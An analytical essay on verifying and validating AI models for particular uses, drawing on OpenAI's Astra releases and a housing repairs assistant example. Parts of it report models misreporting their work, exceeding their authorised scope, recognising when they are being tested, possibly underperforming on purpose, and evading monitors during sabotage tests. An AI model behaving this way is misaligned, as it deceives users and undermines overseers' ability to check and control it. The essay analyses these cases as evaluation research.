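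An analyst who checks every figure against the source might find the model useful anywhere in that range. A firm that sends the figures straight to investors probably couldn't accept even 92.5%. Both are doing financial analysis, but they need different pass marks.

The reply works better for narrower families, whose members have more in common. A developer can reasonably show that a model suits a typical law firm if it both runs benchmarks and studies lawyers at work. Each customer then has to check that it is typical in the ways that matter. The law firm that handles wills, for example, routinely deals with letters about unexpected inheritances, which the developer's tests may not have included.

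### Checking limits that should hold in every use

A developer can also test rules that don't depend on the use, such as the rule that a model should not lie about what it has done. Checking this is verification, but the result also matters for validation. If every use requires honest reports, a model that gives false ones is unfit for all of them. An honest model can still be unfit for a particular use. A repairs assistant, for example, could be honest and still send tenants to an emergency number that the association closed last year.

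There may be fewer universal limits than people expect. For example, a rule against helping anyone break into computers could hinder people whom a bank employs to find weaknesses in its own systems by breaking into them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work at first to a group of testers, so what the model should refuse depended on who was asking.

Testing a rule "in every use" is also hard because nobody can draw a representative sample of every use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no flags, the calculation for failure-free trials would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000 on similar tasks, which is weak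 evidence about the model's behaviour in a different use, such as dealing with a tenant whose boiler is broken.

### Leaving validation to deployers

Another reply is that deployers, the organisations that put a model into use, can validate their own products in context. This mostly accepts the argument that only products can be validated. The two sides disagree about whether validating products is enough.

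Leaving validation to the deploying company isn't enough when the developer runs the product itself. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so there is no separate deployer to study what happens when people ask it about chest pain. OpenAI would have to identify the most common and most dangerous uses and study each one. Google did something like this when it studied people preparing for a doctor's appointment.

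For other products, the reply depends on whether deployers know enough to do the job. As NIST observes, developers know the model but not its use, while users know the use but not the model. Each therefore needs information from the other:

| What the developer would have to give | What the deployer would have to give |
| --- | --- |
| The exact version it tested, and notice before that version changes | The task, the users and the languages they write in |
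| What its tests could and couldn't measure, and how uncertain the results are | What happens to the output, and which tools the model can use |
| Known failures, and the conditions in which they occur | Which mistakes would be costly |
| How long it expects the results to hold | Examples of failures in use, without personal details |

Most of the left-hand column follows NIST's list of what a good evaluation report should explain. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, would add the model's origin, training data, architecture and any components from other suppliers, so that deployers can identify the risks they inherit.

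The repairs assistant shows why both columns matter. If the developer tested the safety rules only in English and a third of the tenants write in Polish, the association needs to know about that gap before it plans its own tests. The developer can't guess which mistakes matter most. Bad advice about a smell of gas could kill someone, whereas a mistake about a dripping tap might do little harm.

Two obstacles are that developers keep their training data secret and that tenants' messages are private. A third is the time required, since spending ten minutes on each customer's description of its work would take a developer with 100,000 business customers about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years for one employee.

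Test cases can replace some of this exchange. The association could write 200 typical messages, list the minimum that an acceptable answer to each must contain, and run the messages on each new version. The developer then doesn't need to understand social housing, but it must provide the new version before it withdraws the old one. The association should keep the messages private so they don't end up in the training data.

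### Stating the operating conditions

In work on self-driving cars, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather during the day. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed defining such domains for AI systems more generally, so that risk assessors have a definite setting to consider.

For the repairs assistant, the association might set these conditions:

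- The messages come from its own tenants, are about repairs and are in English or Polish.
- The assistant can use the appointment calendar and no other tool.
- A member of staff reads every message that mentions gas, smoke or sparks.

These conditions give the model a use specific enough to study, which it lacked before. The association can now collect suitable messages, test the assistant on them and decide how many mistakes it can accept.

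The conditions help only if something keeps the assistant within them. A car can measure rain with a sensor, but no sensor detects whether a message is about repairs, so the association could use a second model to pass other messages to staff. Suppose tenants send 10,000 messages a month, and 4% are about something else, such as rent arrears or a violent partner. If the second model catches 95% of those 400, 20 a month still reach an assistant that nobody has validated for them. The association therefore also has to test how the assistant responds to messages that aren't about repairs.

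A developer can also state conditions, but terms of service that forbid medical use won't stop a worried parent from asking a medical question, just as the tailwind limit didn't stop the crew at Warsaw. Restricting access, as OpenAI did for advanced cybersecurity work, is more effective because it doesn't rely on users reading the terms.

Buyers may object that they are paying for a general model and don't want limits on its use. For most products this isn't a serious problem, because the conditions apply to the product, and the same model can support many others. The objection is stronger for an assistant meant to help with whatever comes up. Narrow conditions would turn it into a different product, and conditions wide enough to avoid that would again leave no definite use to validate it for.

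### Where pre-release safety evaluations belong

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate parts on health, on alignment and on "preparedness". The alignment part covers matters such as obeying restrictions and not deceiving users, and the preparedness part assesses capabilities. The tests answer different questions:

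| Kind of test | Example of a question | Place in the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | Could the model find and exploit unknown security flaws? | Neither verification nor validation |
| Behaviour | Does the model stay within the scope that the user authorised? | Verification against the company's own standard |
| Health benchmark | Does the model answer health questions well? | Evidence about a family of uses, which may support validation |

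On the first question, OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which put the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This result describes a hazard, much like the temperature at which a solvent catches fire. A warehouse manager needs that temperature to store the solvent safely, but it doesn't show whether the solvent meets its specification or removes paint. Similarly, OpenAI's result doesn't show that Astra broke a specification or failed a user.

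OpenAI uses the finding in a similar way. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, the precautions depend on the risks a model presents (Fortune, 2026). Checking that the company has taken the required precautions is verification, while asking whether they are enough to protect hospitals and banks is closer to validation. If OpenAI had promised never to release a model at the Critical level, the capability test would also have verified whether it kept that promise.

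A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong tools or instructions. The model might also underperform on purpose. Astra could do so undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

Behaviour tests rely on a model acting the same way in a test as in use. This assumption may be becoming less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test.

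### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

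The model failed verification because OpenAI found that it fell short of the company's own standard for behaviour. OpenAI did not shelve it because it was too capable, since the company had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, with extra protections, less than four weeks earlier.

The tests also did not show that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for any particular customer. A company that used the model only to summarize documents, without outside tools, might never have seen it exceed its authority. But OpenAI planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, for more complex tasks with less human help. Users who leave an agent to work alone depend on it to stay within its limits and report honestly.

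Setting a standard for staying within scope is harder than applying it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said that it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. A developer could make a model pass any test of scope by training it to ask permission at every step, but few people would want to use it. The right balance depends on what users need, so choosing it is part of validation, and it differs between users. A programmer working on a spare laptop may want an agent that tries everything, while a hospital's IT department would want one that stops and asks.

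OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, and that it cut off the models' internet access before resuming.

In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That sounds related to one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in the new models, or OpenAI may have thought improvements elsewhere outweighed it. Jain reportedly mentioned a bar but gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell from those remarks which explanation is right.

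### When a result lapses

OpenAI's results from early September would have been a poor guide to GPT-6.1 Astra. On 3 September the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the next version lost some of that improvement. A test result applies to one version of a system, in the surroundings and for the use that the testers had in mind. If one of these changes, whoever relies on the result has to work out which part of the evidence no longer holds:

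| Change | What to repeat | Example from the repairs assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change that should leave behaviour as it was | Verification | A programmer rewrites the code that looks up free appointments. Testers confirm that it finds the same ones as before. |
| Different users or data | Validation | The association takes over a block of flats with heat pumps, which none of its tenants had until now. |
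| A new version of the model | Both | The new model gives shorter answers. Testers check them against the association's rules, and then check that tenants can still follow the advice. |
| A new use | Both | The association lets the assistant order repairs. It needs a new rule about how much the assistant may spend, and a trial to see whether it orders the right work. |

There are exceptions. If the rewritten code finds different appointments, the association has to ask whether tenants are worse off, which is a validation question. If the specification includes a statistical target, such as correctly judging the urgency of 95% of tenants' messages, new tenants change the population that the target describes. The association then has to verify again that the software meets the target, even though the software hasn't changed.

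An update can change a product in ways that no rule covers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's advice for developers moving to the new model. GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed answers, so a developer may have told it to be concise. The new model is more concise by default, and OpenAI suggests reconsidering such instructions. A repairs assistant that kept the old instruction might now leave out the step about turning off the water.

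When the user's intention is unclear, the new model may also propose a next step and wait for confirmation. That is sensible in a conversation, but if the association uses the model to sort the day's messages overnight, it could stop at midnight with a question that nobody reads until morning. The association could not have predicted this from the old version's clean record.

Developers can renew their own part of the evidence. When OpenAI updated two other models in October 2026, it published new evaluations in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covering health questions, honesty towards users and attempts to get round the safety rules. These evaluations don't renew the validation that customers did on the previous versions.

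Repeating everything is rarely possible. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a housing association that ran a six-month trial on each version would still be studying the first when the second came out. An assurance case can reduce the work, because it shows which claims depend on the model. If the association has shown that staff respond promptly to urgent cases, a new model doesn't automatically undermine that finding. It would if it marked twice as many cases urgent, so the association should first check how many cases the new model marks urgent.

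### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages it from improving an AI model every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review some changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

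1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each one.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of an eye-screening device might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require the company to photograph 400 patients with that camera, have specialists grade their eyes, and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity both stay above the original targets.

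Under the plan, the manufacturer and the FDA make the hardest judgment once, at the beginning, when they decide what evidence would show that the updated device is still fit for its use. Each update then only has to meet written criteria, which is verification. This is efficient while the criteria remain suitable, but they can become outdated if clinics start to see different patients.

The plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw and that keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that wanted the device to detect glaucoma as well would need to go back to the FDA. The plan should limit how many retrained models the manufacturer may test on the same 400 patients, or require new patients each time, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

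Such a plan would be hard to write for a general-purpose model, because the developer can't predict everything that a new round of training will change. OpenAI presumably didn't plan for GPT-6.1 Astra to become less accurate about its own work. Deployers could still use the idea. The housing association could decide now, before it is tempted by a cheaper model, which tests a new version must pass for tenants to use it.

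### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch some unplanned changes. In its comments on NIST's outline, TechNet asked for continuous checks on performance, behaviour and security while a system is in use, and for further testing when important measurements change.

Rare failures take a long time to show up in such measurements. Suppose staff at the association check 2,000 of the assistant's answers each month, and normally 1 in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. If an update doubles that rate, they can expect to find four dangerous answers a month instead of two. But even at the old rate, chance would produce four or more in about one month out of seven. Staff would need several months to be confident that the assistant had got worse, and tenants would receive dangerous answers in the meantime.

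Monitors must also be able to recognise a failure. A tenant who gets bad advice, gives up and lives with a cold flat may never complain, so the association's records would show only a short conversation and no further messages. The association could detect such failures by phoning a random sample of tenants a week later to ask whether the repair was done.

Developers usually monitor for other problems. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its public products, which it says takes significant computing power. This is verification that continues during use, because it checks for actions that break the company's rules. It won't detect that a tenant's flat is cold, and it may also miss some of the actions it is meant to catch, since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

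When monitoring finds a problem, someone has to be able to act on it. The quickest remedy for a bad update is to go back to the previous version, but the association can do that only if the developer still offers it.
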